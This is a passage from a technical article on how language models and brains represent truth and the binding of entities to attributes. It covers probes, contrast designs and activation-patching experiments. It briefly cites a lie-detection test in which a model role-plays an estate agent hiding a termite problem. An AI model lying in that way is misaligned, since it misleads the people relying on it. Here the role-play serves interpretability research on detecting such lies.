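In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, so t_P ranks negated statements almost perfectly in reverse. Averaged over equal numbers of both kinds, true and false statements have the same mean along t_P, and this average alone would suggest that t_P is unrelated to truth. On affirmative statements alone, the contrast is 2(t_G + t_P), which explains why the earlier probes failed.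 After Bürger and colleagues subtracted the topic means and averaged the true and false statements of each dataset, two principal components explained over 60% of the remaining variance, and these matched t_G and t_P with cosines of 0.98 and 0.97.

The cancellation helps here because it removes the part of the signal that fails to generalise. A difference-in-means computed on balanced data, with a fitted threshold, classified statements on unseen topics with 92.2% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression. When the model played roles such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem, the difference-in-means distinguished lies from honest replies with 90.5% accuracy, while logistic regression reached 79% and varied widely between training runs.

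This example also shows a weakness in the idea of an "XOR feature", which is that the label counted as the XOR depends on which two factors are treated as basic. The product τp is +1 for the true statement "Calgary is in Canada" and for the false statement "Calgary is not in Canada", so it records whether the city and country match, regardless of "not". If match and negation are treated as the basic factors instead, truth is their XOR and t_G is the interaction term. More generally, each of the labels x, y and xy is the XOR of the other two, and no pair is mathematically more basic. Whether a label produces a mean shift depends only on the length of its vector. For example, truth produces one of the clearest mean shifts that researchers have found in language models, even though it is the XOR of match and negation.

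### Neurons that respond to combinations

Neuroscientists found the same structure in the brain before anyone looked for it in language models. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to several task variables at once. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* distinguishes a linear form, in which the variables' effects add up, from a nonlinear form, in which they do not. For two binary variables, these forms are additive and conjunctive codes, respectively.

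A neuron that fires at rate 1 for a single combination and 0 for the other three has m, u, v and w all equal to ¼. Its mean activity differs by ½ between the two values of either variable, and also between the two values of their XOR. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) describes cells like this in animals that had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to find a reward. The direction of the reward was the XOR of the two cues, and neurons carrying it were spread unevenly across the posterior cortex. The XOR mattered for behaviour in this task, unlike the arbitrary combinations in Marks's test.

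Interactions can also arise even when no task requires them. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016) simulated a reservoir network, a recurrent network in which the internal connections usually stay random and only the output is trained. Of its 1,000 units, 99.9% showed a statistically significant interaction between an animal's choice and the phase of the task. Significance only means that w is detectably different from zero, and the simulation doesn't settle how strongly brains use such codes. The evidence from real neurons is mixed. The review of single-neuron selectivity reports that the linear form is rare in recordings, while *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (2022) found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas it compared.

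The advantage and drawback of a conjunctive code depend on the relative lengths of the three vectors. The advantage, as *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) summarises it, is that interactions add dimensions, so a simple linear readout can extract many different labels. If u, v and w are perpendicular and equally long, the four average activations form a regular tetrahedron, and a linear readout can separate them into any two groups. The drawback appears when a readout is applied to a new condition. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes a test in which a decoder is trained to tell circles from triangles on red shapes only and is then tested on blue ones. If w is zero and the four activations form a square, the decoder transfers perfectly. For the tetrahedron, |u|² −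 |w|² is zero and a decoder based on the class means falls to chance. Silvia Bernardi and colleagues presented work on this subject, which they called the geometry of abstraction, at the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019).

The balance between main effect and interaction can change with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), coloured stimuli signalled one of two contexts, and the researchers tested whether neurons' preferences for one context over the other were correlated across two sets of colours. Early in learning there was no significant correlation (r = −0.15), but by the end it was positive (r = 0.37). If each neuron's preference is u + w in one set and u − w in the other, where u is the main effect and w is the interaction, the correlation is positive when u varies more than w across neurons. On this reading, the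 two effects were initially similar in size, and the main effect was larger by the end of learning.

### When one vector represents a whole scene

In all these cases, an activation has one value of x and one of y. An image with a red car and a black ball contains two such combinations, and a network that compresses the whole image into one vector has to combine both in that vector. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, turns an image into one vector of length 1 and a caption into another, and scores their match by the cosine between them.

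Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, derived a lemma about an idealised version of such a model. In it, a red car and a black ball have exactly the same embedding as a black car and a red ball. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The vector for a scene with two objects is as similar as possible to the vectors of those objects and as dissimilar as possible to all others. If the vectors of all objects sum to roughly zero, the best choice is the normalised sum of the two.
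- Giving an object a colour shrinks its vector slightly and adds a small multiple of the vector for the colour word.
- Both objects are equally related to each colour, so that "red" adds the same amount to a car as to a ball.

Each scene then adds up to car plus ball plus a bit of red plus a bit of black. Kang and colleagues call the second assumption strong, but they show that the result still holds with some random noise in the added vector.

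The four-term formula shows why the pairing disappears. Let x be the object and y the colour. One scene contains the combinations (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), whose activations sum to 2m + 2w. The other contains (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), which sum to 2m − 2w. Up to a factor of two, summing the objects in a scene is the same as averaging over one class of the XOR label, so the scenes can differ only in the interaction term w. The second and third assumptions together make each object's code additive, so w is zero and the two scenes have the same embedding. If "red" changed a car's vector more than a ball's, w would not be zero and the embeddings would differ.

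The lemma is therefore weaker evidence against real models than the paper's title suggests. Its first assumption is also stricter than necessary. For basic recognition, an image of a car and a ball only needs to be closer to "car" than to "dog", and many embeddings other than the exact optimum satisfy this. CLIP still performs about as badly as the lemma predicts, though. On CLEVR-bind, a test of attribute binding where guessing scores 25%, two versions of CLIP scored 22.2% and 20.2%. On a set of objects in natural colours, where guessing scores 50%, they did better, scoring 71.3% and 63.1%, perhaps because typical colours violate the third assumption. When Kang and colleagues kept CLIP unchanged but compared every image patch with every word, a small network trained on those comparisons reached 39.9% and 95.7% on the two tests. Much of the missing information was evidently in the separate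 patch and word vectors and was lost when the model reduced each image and each caption to a single vector.

A single vector can also keep the pairing without any interaction term. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a code that multiplies each item by a matrix for its role before adding. A duck on a capybara becomes A·duck + B·capybara, and a capybara on a duck becomes A·capybara + B·duck. The two differ by (A − B)(duck − capybara), which is zero only in special cases such as A = B, the plain sum. At the end of a passage, a network could similarly store Alice's country in one role and Bob's in another. The assignment would then appear as a mean shift at that position, because within a swap pair Alice's country determines the whole assignment.

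### The claim with its conditions

Conjunctive structure can appear as a single mean shift when the classes are defined by the XOR of two factors. If all four combinations of the factors are equally common, the difference in mean activation between the two values of either factor contains none of their interaction, while the difference between the XOR classes contains only the interaction. The XOR difference is nonzero exactly when the activation being averaged has an interaction term for those two factors. This is also exactly when a linear probe trained on the XOR label with a convex loss can beat a constant guess.

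For Alice and Bob, this means that sorting the activations at both countries' names by who lives where will reveal a conjunctive code, in which the vector for France changes when Alice lives there, beyond what Alice adds to every country. The contrast will show no difference if "France" only carries a mark that matches the one on "Alice", because each token's code is then additive. A null result is therefore evidence against a conjunctive code at that token and layer, but the model may still encode who lives in France.

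## Theory: which contrasts recover binding, worked on one example

Other comparisons can find the marks that sorting by the assignment misses. Which comparison works depends on the code, so it helps to try several on the same numbers.

The two-coordinate example needs only one addition, the activations at the names. As before, f(France) is (2, 0), f(Thailand) is (−2, 0), and the mark is (0, −1) for the first pair and (0, 1) for the second. Let Alice's own vector be (1, 0) and Bob's (−1, 0), with the same two marks. With Alice first in both texts, the swap pair has these activations:

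| Text | "Alice" | "Bob" | "France" | "Thailand" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand. | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| Alice lives in Thailand. Bob lives in France. | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) |

### Sorting by pair index

The simplest change is to sort the countries' activations by place instead of by country. The countries in the first pair have activations (2, −1) and (−2, −1), with mean (0, −1). Those in the second pair have (−2, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (0, 1). The difference is (0, 2), which is Δ. In general, writing E for an average,

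E[Z | k=1] − E[Z | k=0] = Δ + Σₐ [P(a | k=1) − P(a | k=0)] f(a)

Balancing the countries removes their vectors and leaves the marks, whereas balancing the order in the attribute contrast removed the marks and left the country vectors.

Feng and Steinhardt estimate Δ by subtracting the first country's activation in one random context from the second country's activation in another, then averaging over many such draws. They do the same for the names, because a network may mark names and countries with different vectors. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) averages over 200 contexts in the hope that the content cancels, but it won't cancel exactly. If a typical country's vector lies a distance σ from the average country's, and there are many countries to draw from, the residue after n contexts has a typical length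 of σ√(2/n), or 0.1σ for n = 200. Including both members of every swap pair removes this residue.

The second country also differs from the first in ways unrelated to binding, such as coming later in the text and following another complete sentence. Any trace of these differences in the activations becomes part of the estimated Δ, and more data does not remove it. Feng and colleagues suspect that differences in average activations contain systematic errors of this kind, which contribute nothing to binding.

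The names need randomising too. Suppose the network uses no marks but copies the resident's vector g(e) into the activation at the country. If Alice always comes first, sorting by position gives a difference of g(Bob) − g(Alice), which looks like a mark. If both names are equally common in both positions, the difference is zero. A conjunctive code also gives zero, provided that each combination of person and country comes first and second equally often. Marks that vary randomly from text to text average to zero as well, so a null result has several possible explanations.

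### Exchanging countries, names or sentences

A swap pair allows a more direct comparison. The researcher subtracts each token's activation in the first text from its activation in the second. "France" moves from (2, −1) to (2, 1), a change of +Δ. "Thailand" moves from (−2, 1) to (−2, −1), a change of −Δ, so the average change is zero.

Pairing the texts doesn't help by itself because, as *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes, the difference of the means equals the average of the paired differences when matched pairs are weighted equally. The signs have to follow the pair index. If the researcher keeps the sign of the change for a country that moves from first to second place and reverses it for one that moves the other way, both changes become +Δ. Each country's own vector cancels within the pair, so without noise a single swap pair is enough to recover Δ.

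Pooling affects a conjunctive code differently. In the four-term formula, when the resident of France changes from Alice to Bob, the activation at "France" changes by −2v − 2w and the activation at "Thailand" changes by 2v − 2w. Averaging these changes without flipping either sign gives −2w, so the same pooling that cancels the marks isolates the interaction.

Exchanging the countries also has the drawback mentioned at the start, that France changes its resident and its place together. Two other exchanges separate these effects. Starting from "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.", the activation at "France" changes as follows:

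| Exchange | Does the assignment change? | Change with marks | Change with a copied resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | Δ | g(Bob) − g(Alice) |
| Names | Yes | 0 | g(Bob) − g(Alice) |
| Whole sentences | No | Δ | 0 |

If the network uses marks, exchanging the names reverses who lives where without changing either country's activation. The names' activations change instead, because Alice now has the second mark and Bob the first. Exchanging whole sentences changes the mark on every name and country but not who lives where. A researcher can therefore distinguish a mark from a copied name by making all three exchanges, but not by using the usual swap pair alone.

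### One vector for the whole passage

So far, each country has had its own activation. In the role code that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, with a fixed matrix for each role, one vector at the end of the passage could hold the whole assignment:

r = Ax + By

Here x is the vector for Alice's country and y is the vector for Bob's. The form is plausible for a transformer because an attention layer also adds transformed copies of other tokens' vectors, though Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the match is not exact.

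For a separate small example, let France be (1, 0) and Thailand (0, 1). Let A write a country's two numbers into the first two of four coordinates, and let B write them into the last two. Then r is (1, 0, 0, 1) when Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand, and (0, 1, 1, 0) when they live the other way round. The difference between the two texts is

(Ax + By) − (Ay + Bx) = (A − B)(x − y)

which is (1, −1, −1, 1) here. This direction separates the two texts perfectly, but it depends on the countries. If Japan is (−1, −1), the same exchange between France and Japan gives (2, 1, −2, −1), whose cosine with the previous direction is only 0.32. And since every ordered pair of countries has a reverse with the opposite difference, the average over all ordered pairs is zero.

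To avoid this, the researcher can fix both the role and the country, for instance by comparing texts in which Alice lives in France with texts in which she lives in Thailand. With N equally common countries and no two people in the same one, this contrast is

[A − B/(N − 1)] [f(France) − f(Thailand)]

With two countries, this contrast is again the swap difference, because Alice's country determines Bob's. With many countries, the B term almost disappears and the contrast approaches a direction for Alice's country alone. An attribute contrast can therefore recover an assignment if the activation represents each person's country in a separate role and each label includes both the person and the country.

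Wattenberg and Viégas also explain how to read the code back using the dot product of r with A·France, which measures how strongly France is present as Alice's country. In the example, A·France is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the dot product is 1 for the first text and 0 for the second. The two roles can also share coordinates. If A and B are random rotations and the countries' vectors are nearly perpendicular, the same dot products work approximately, with more error because there are twice as many directions to keep apart. A search for recurring directions would then probably return A·France and B·France as two unrelated features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features.

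*A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* describes a brain imaging experiment in which people read sentences such as "The truck hit the ball" and "The ball hit the truck". A linear classifier could distinguish their meanings using activity in one region of the cortex, lmSTC. The sentences are a swap pair with two roles, agent and patient, so a role code would produce this result, and a conjunctive code could too.

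### The difference of differences

To isolate an interaction, the researcher needs all four combinations of person and country. The first step is to measure how much the activation at "France" changes when Alice replaces Bob as the resident. The second is to measure the same change at "Thailand" and subtract:

D = [Z(Alice, France) − Z(Bob, France)] − [Z(Alice, Thailand) − Z(Bob, Thailand)]

In the four-term formula, the first bracket is 2v + 2w and the second is 2v − 2w, so D is 4w, twice the XOR contrast. For example, let m be zero, u = (2, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0) and w = (0, 0, 0.5). Replacing Bob with Alice changes the activation by (0, 2, 1) at "France" and by (0, 2, −1) at "Thailand". Subtracting the second change from the first gives (0, 0, 2), which is 4w.

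D is zero for any additive code, including one with marks. This holds even if the data favour one order, as long as every text contains both people and both countries. In each text one pair is first and the other second, so Alice in France and Bob in Thailand together contribute one mark of each kind, as do Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. The role code also gives zero if the two factors are Alice's country and Bob's country, because r is a sum of one term for each factor.

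A nonzero D does not prove that a network encodes combinations separately from their parts, because interactions depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a coordinate is 3 for Alice in France, 2 for Bob in France, 2 for Alice in Thailand and 1 for Bob in Thailand. Then D is zero. If a later step squares the values, they become 9, 4, 4 and 1, and D is 2. Transformers rescale activations between layers, so some interaction is likely even where the underlying code is additive.

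Taylor and Xu (2022) used this design on colour and form in *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*. They scanned 12 people watching spirals that were red or green and turned clockwise or anticlockwise. In each brain region, they subtracted the activity pattern for red anticlockwise spirals from the pattern for red clockwise ones, and did the same for green. They trained a linear classifier to tell the red differences from the green differences and tested it on held-out scanning runs. If the effects of colour and direction add, the red and green differences have the same mean and the classifier should score 50%. They repeated the analysis with colour and direction swapped and averaged the accuracies.

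In early visual areas V1 to V4 combined, accuracy was 56.1% with the 400 most active voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) and 55.8% with 500, both significantly above chance. With 100 and 200 voxels it was 53.7% and 51.4%, neither significant. A classifier can sometimes succeed because two classes differ in spread, so Taylor and Xu also removed the difference between the class means. Accuracy with 300 voxels then fell from 55.2% to 50.09%, so the signal was a difference between the class means.

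A second set of scans used swap pairs. Some blocks alternated every second between red clockwise and green anticlockwise spirals, and others between red anticlockwise and green clockwise ones. Blood flow changes too slowly to follow the alternation, so the scanner recorded roughly the sum of the two patterns. As in the idealised version of CLIP, the sums for the two kinds of block can differ only through the interaction term. Accuracy in V1 to V4 reached 56.9% with 300 voxels and stayed above 53% for every number of voxels tried.

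The squaring example shows why this evidence is stronger than that from the difference patterns. Taylor and Xu rescaled each recorded pattern before analysing it, which could create a small interaction between additive effects. But in the alternating blocks an additive code predicts identical patterns before rescaling, and these stay identical afterwards. Still, the effect is small and somewhat fragile. When Taylor and Xu selected voxels by the activation threshold from an earlier study that used the same spirals, they found no significant effect. With 13 people and a different form feature, spiky versus curvy patterns, neither analysis found reliable evidence of an interaction.

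Taylor and Xu conclude that the brain's coding of colour and form is overwhelmingly additive, with a small interaction for simple forms in early visual areas. They suggest that shared location on the brain's visual maps could bind the features instead, much as a shared mark would in a language model. *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship*, a review, adds that it is not always clear what a classifier of brain scans uses, so inferences about neurons need caution.

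### Squaring the differences

Swap differences cancel when averaged because half of them have the opposite sign. Multiplying each difference d by its own transpose before averaging avoids this. The product ddᵀ is a square table of each coordinate of d multiplied by every coordinate of d, and it is the same for d and −d. In the example, the change is (0, 2) at "France" and (0, −2) at "Thailand". Both give a table with 4 in the bottom-right entry and 0 elsewhere, so the average is also this table, ΔΔᵀ. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, then returns the second coordinate axis. This is the line along which the marks differ, but the method does not show which end belongs to the second pair.

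For the role code, squaring recovers more than any single direction could. The average is

E[ddᵀ] = (A − B) E[(x − y)(x − y)ᵀ] (A − B)ᵀ

With France, Thailand and Japan as above, the average d is zero, but this table has two nonzero components. They span the plane of vectors whose last two coordinates are the negatives of the first two, and every swap difference lies in that plane. For a conjunctive code, the average over the activations at both countries is 4vvᵀ + 4wwᵀ, so the result mixes the interaction with the ordinary effect of the resident.

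Researchers already use PCA on paired differences to find directions for concepts. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, uses labelled examples to choose the sign, reversing the direction if the positive examples have a lower average projection than the negative ones. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a majority vote over labelled examples in each layer. For marks, the labels would be first and second place. But anyone with those labels can sign the differences and average them directly, so squaring is most useful when the labels are missing or when no choice of signs gives a common direction, as in the role code.

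Ordinary PCA also subtracts the mean first, so if every difference equals Δ, nothing is left. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by a random sign before PCA, which brings the mean close to zero, so subtracting it removes little. Unsigned swap differences already have a mean of zero.

The larger weakness is that squaring also stops noise from cancelling. Suppose the first coordinate has a variance of 3 across texts, for reasons unrelated to binding. The difference between two independent texts then has a variance of 6 in the first coordinate, compared with 4 from the marks in the second. PCA returns the first coordinate, which is the wrong one, however many texts there are. The signed average still approaches (0, 2).

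One possible remedy is contrastive PCA (*Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, 2017), which finds directions with high variance in a target dataset and low variance in a background dataset. Here the background could be differences between texts that vary in the same irrelevant ways but keep each country in the same place. Its variances would be 6 and 0, and subtracting them from the target's 6 and 4 leaves 0 and 4. This works only if the background has the same irrelevant variation as the target.

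### Treating pairs of tokens as the data

All the designs so far average something computed at one position. Binding relates two tokens, so a more natural datum is a name paired with a country. A pair is bound if that person lives in that country and unbound otherwise. Each text in the swap pair has two bound pairs and two unbound ones.

Concatenating the two activations is not enough to recover binding. In each text, every name and every country appears once in a bound pair and once in an unbound pair, so the bound and unbound classes have the same mean, whatever code the network uses. By the theorem about equal means, no linear probe on the concatenated vector can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. This holds even if the activation at "France" contains a perfect copy of Alice's vector.

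Multiplying the activations solves the problem. Write the activation at a name as Z₁ = c₁ + sp and the one at a country as Z₂ = c₂ + tq. The signs s and t are −1 in the first pair and +1 in the second, p and q are half the differences between the marks, and c₁ and c₂ are everything else. In a bound pair the signs match, so st is +1. In an unbound pair it is −1. If c₁ and c₂ are unrelated to the signs, and their joint distribution is the same in both classes, then

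E[Z₁Z₂ᵀ | bound] − E[Z₁Z₂ᵀ | unbound] = 2pqᵀ

The difference in means works again because the marks now enter as a product that has the same sign for every bound pair. This difference yields a matrix M for a bilinear readout with score Z₁ᵀMZ₂.

In the example, p and q are both (0, 1), so the matrix should have rows (0, 0) and (0, 2). The two texts in the table at the start instead give rows (0, −2) and (0, 2). The extra −2 appears because Alice comes first in both texts, so her own vector always accompanies the first mark. Texts with Bob first give rows (0, 2) and (0, 2), and averaging the two matrices gives the correct one. With the corrected M, the score for Alice and France is 2 in the first text and −2 in the second, and the scores for Alice and Thailand are the reverse.

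This design also works when the marks change from text to text, where sorting by pair index fails. If names and countries share the marks from the earlier example (−1 and 1, 4 and −3, 0 and 6), the average product over the three texts is 10.5 for bound pairs and about −4.3 for unbound ones. With more than two pairs, the difference is proportional to the covariance between the names' marks and the countries' marks. In that case, n fixed marks can give up to n − 1 independent directions.

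*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea inside attention. An attention head computes a query vector at the token receiving information and a key vector at each token it might attend to, and it scores each match by the dot product of the two vectors. For a chosen feature, Lee and colleagues hold the other feature constant, average the product of query and key over matching pairs, and subtract the average over mismatched pairs. Their derivation assumes that the features are independent and average to zero. The zero-average condition is stronger than necessary, because nonzero averages cancel in the subtraction if they are the same for matching and mismatched keys.

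A singular value decomposition then splits the resulting matrix into paired directions, one for queries and one for keys, in order of importance. Lee and colleagues tested this on small attention heads trained with two features of known dimension. The method recovered the correct dimensions when both features fit into the head's vectors. When the features did not fit, the heads compressed them into overlapping directions, and the method recovered the wrong dimensions. The method also requires the researcher to decide in advance what counts as a match, and the network may divide the information differently.

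Feng and colleagues obtain M from the model's behaviour instead. They move the marks of both pairs to their midpoint, so that the model's answers about who lives where are at chance. They then consider small changes to a name's activation and a country's activation, and measure the average probability of the correct answers. If binding strength depends on the product of the two changes, its second derivative with respect to them is M. Unlike averaging, which finds directions that correlate with binding in the data, this procedure finds directions that affect the model's answers.

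Products are less suited to conjunctive codes. Let e be half the difference between the activations at "Alice" and "Bob". Over both countries the design gives 2evᵀ, because the interaction has opposite signs at "France" and "Thailand" and cancels. Using France alone keeps the interaction and gives 2e(v + w)ᵀ. A role code has only one activation per passage, but the researcher can multiply r by the vector of one of the two countries. Subtracting the average product for Bob's country from the average for Alice's gives (A − B)K, where K is E[xxᵀ] − E[xyᵀ]. Unlike the plain swap difference, this does not vanish over all ordered pairs.

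### Controls and results by code

Balanced order matters most for sorting by pair index and for products, because without it a person's own vector can look like a mark. For swap differences, the three exchanges prevent this confusion.

When a direction could depend on particular words, as it does in the role code, the researcher needs to estimate it with some names and countries and test it with held-out ones. When Lee and colleagues computed the matrix for the order of pairs in language models, they asked about the same item in every text, then tested the result on items they had not used.

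PCA and singular value decomposition always return a leading direction, even from noise, and a difference of differences estimated from finite data is never exactly zero. To measure how large a result chance alone produces, we can randomly shuffle the labels "bound" and "unbound" within each text and repeat the calculation many times. For the difference of differences, we shuffle the labels of the four combinations instead.

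Random directions serve as a control when a researcher changes activations along a recovered direction. A random vector should have the same length as the one it replaces, and a random subspace should have the same number of dimensions. In the small attention heads that Lee and colleagues trained, exchanging random subspaces became more effective as the features' dimensions approached the size of the whole key, because the exchange then replaced nearly all of the key. So a large subspace that transfers binding is weak evidence unless a random subspace of the same size fails to transfer it.

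| Design | Additive code with marks | Role code r = Ax + By | Conjunctive code | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast by pair index | Δ | Does not apply: one activation per text | 0 | Balanced order and contents; random directions |
| Average swap difference | 0 unsigned; Δ with signs by pair index | 0 over all ordered pairs | −2w unsigned | Exchanges of names and of sentences; held-out contents |
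| Difference of differences | 0 | 0 | 4w | Shuffled combinations; held-out data |
| Average of ddᵀ | ΔΔᵀ, without a sign | A subspace that contains every swap difference | 4vvᵀ + 4wwᵀ | Background differences; random subspaces |
| Products of bound and unbound pairs | 2pqᵀ | (A − B)K | 2evᵀ | Balanced order; shuffled pairs; held-out contents |

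## Interventions in pretrained language models: what averaging by order recovers

A contrast between recorded activations shows that two groups differ, but not that the model uses the difference. Testing that requires changing activations while the model runs and seeing whether its answers change. Feng and Steinhardt did this for the contrast by pair index and found that the resulting vector controls which person the model says lives in which place.

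The Alice and Bob passages come from the main task, CAPITALS, in which each name, country and capital is one token long. Each passage is followed by a question about which city one of the two people lives in. The answer, Paris or Bangkok, does not appear in the passage, so the model has to find the right country and then recall its capital. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b.

### Replacing one activation at a time

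Before estimating any average, Feng and Steinhardt replaced whole activations. They ran the model on one passage, such as the one about Alice and Bob, and on a second with different people and countries, such as Carol in Japan and David in Peru. They then replaced the activations at "France" in every layer with those at "Japan". They left the first passage's other activations unchanged, including those that would normally have taken in information from the replaced token.

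When asked about Alice, the model now favoured Japan's capital, while its answer about Bob stayed the same. When Feng and Steinhardt also replaced the activations for Alice's name with those for Carol's, the model gave Japan's capital for Carol, and when asked about Alice, it gave all the candidates roughly equal probabilities. They call this property *factorizability*. For names, they had to replace the activation at the next token too, because it also carried binding information.

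The result is evidence against a code that links a country to a person only by copying the person's name. If Carol's vector had been the only thing linking "Japan" to a person, "Japan" would have matched nobody in the first passage. The model linked it to Alice, so "Japan" must also have carried something that "France" had carried before, such as a marker for the first pair.

But perhaps the model needs no mark because it uses the token's position. LLaMA models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which in every layer rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on each token's position in the text. The models do not add position to the activations, so Feng and Steinhardt could leave an activation unchanged and make the model treat it as if it were elsewhere. They shifted the two names step by step until the names had swapped positions, then did the same with the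 countries.

If the model used location to link names to countries, moving them should have reversed its answers. Moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving the countries produced a slight, gradual shift toward whichever country came later, regardless of which person the question asked about. Feng and Steinhardt think this bias may arise because RoPE weakens attention to distant tokens, and their calibration corrects for it. So the link is already in the activations when the question comes, though the model could have put it there by counting the pairs as it read them.

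### Exchanging the marks

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference Δ between the two marks by averaging over 500 samples with random names and countries. Averaging works here because the class label is the pair index, so the names and countries cancel and Δ remains.

They then added Δ to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. If the code is additive, "France" now has the mark of the second pair and should match "Bob". With the marks exchanged, the model should be wrong almost every time, whereas a model without usable marks would still guess right about half the time. The table gives LLaMA-30b's accuracy, scored against the original passage.

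| Exchange of marks | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Countries and names | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Swapping the marks on only the countries or only the names reverses the answers, and swapping both restores them. The answer therefore depends on whether the marks on a name and a country match, as expected of a relation between tokens. Random vectors of the same length as Δ have no effect, so the direction of Δ matters, not just its size.

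The marks also seem to form a continuous space. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt subtracted Δ from the second pair, so both pairs had the same mark and the model's accuracy fell to chance. They then gave the pairs new marks, made from weighted sums of the differences measured in three-pair passages. Nearly any two marks, even ones well outside the range of the original three, restored high accuracy if they were far enough apart. When the marks were close together, accuracy stayed near 50%.

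### Other tasks and an exception

Several variations gave the same result. One added a step by listing which colour the resident of each city likes and asking for a person's favourite colour. LLaMA-65b answered 73% of these questions correctly for the first person and 79% for the second. Exchanging one set of marks reduced accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and exchanging both brought it back to 71% and 77%. On passages with three pairs, the interventions worked for most tasks in the LLaMA and Pythia families, and worked better in larger models.

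Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the marks were specific to passages about capitals. They replaced the differences between the marks in three-pair CAPITALS passages with differences estimated from another task. Chance was 0.33.

| Source of the differences | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
|---|---|
| CAPITALS | 0.88 |
| PARALLEL: all names, then all countries | 0.87 |
| FRUITS: people and the food they like | 0.80 |
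| SHAPES: shapes and their colours | 0.71 |
| BIOS: people and short biographies | 0.47 |
| No vector | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

A typical PARALLEL passage says that Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively, so "Alice" is grammatically no closer to "France" than "Bob" is. Vectors from these passages still work almost as well as those from CAPITALS itself. Evidently Δ does not just record which words share a sentence. The weak result for BIOS is less informative, because each biography is roughly one sentence long and the method estimates a vector for a single token.

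In one task, the model did not use marks. Feng and Steinhardt placed an answer key before a film review, for example "C: Negative" on one line and "A: Positive" on the next. The model had to reply with the letter for the review's sentiment. LLaMA-30b could not do this, so they used tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They then made a second version with the two letters swapped and the words left in place.

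This corresponds to exchanging the names in the Alice and Bob example. The pair index at "Negative" is the same in both versions, so if the word's activation contained only its meaning and a mark, copying it from one version to the other would do nothing. But copying only the activations at the end of each line, for the word fragment "ative" and the space after it, reversed the model's answers almost completely. The word's own activation already contained the information about the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*. Averaging by pair index would miss it in balanced data, because both a copied letter and an interaction between letter and word cancel out in that contrast.

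### The objection that the marks encode order

In all of these tasks, the first entity goes with the first attribute and the second with the second. Feng and Steinhardt sorted their activations by order, so Δ could be a representation of order that the model uses for binding, rather than a representation of binding itself.

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) offer evidence for this reading. Each of their 1,000 passages puts seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and so on) and ends with "Box Z contains the", which the model has to complete. They also created five more datasets with other relations, such as selling and pushing. They ran PCA, without labels, on the activations at the box's letter in the final sentence. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly in layer 8, the activations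 lined up along the first component by the box's place in the list. Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5 and Pythia showed similar patterns.

To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues changed the activation x of the first box's letter to

x* = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here B projects onto the first two components, v is a step along the first, and β is the number of steps. Dai and colleagues set the step size to 2.5 and the scale α to 3. In one passage, the objects were, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. As β rose from one to six, the model's answer for the first box, originally coffee, became stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. Each step usually moved the answer one place down the list, but the third repeated "map" and the fourth skipped "coat". They explain that each place occupies a range of values along the component, so a step can stay within a range or jump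 over one. On average, an object's score peaked when the number of steps roughly equalled its distance from the start of the list.

The formula adds a multiple of Bx as well as the steps, so it also enlarges the activation's existing coordinates. A second version of the experiment avoids this. Dai and colleagues took the average difference, within the subspace, between boxes at a later position and boxes at the first position, then added a multiple of it to the first box's activation. This difference-in-means by order shifted the answers in much the same way.

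They also checked that the first component does not simply count tokens. Opening a passage with filler such as "I will find out that" moves every box to a later token position without changing their order. The component correlated strongly with a box's order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

Their most direct test of the objection was to remove the relation. The new passages mentioned the same objects and boxes in the same order, but said, for instance, that there was an apple here and a Box E somewhere else. If the component encoded binding, an object's value should no longer have matched the value of the box mentioned with it. The correlation between these values was only slightly lower than before. Dai and colleagues conclude that the component mainly encodes order and carries little information about whether a relation holds.

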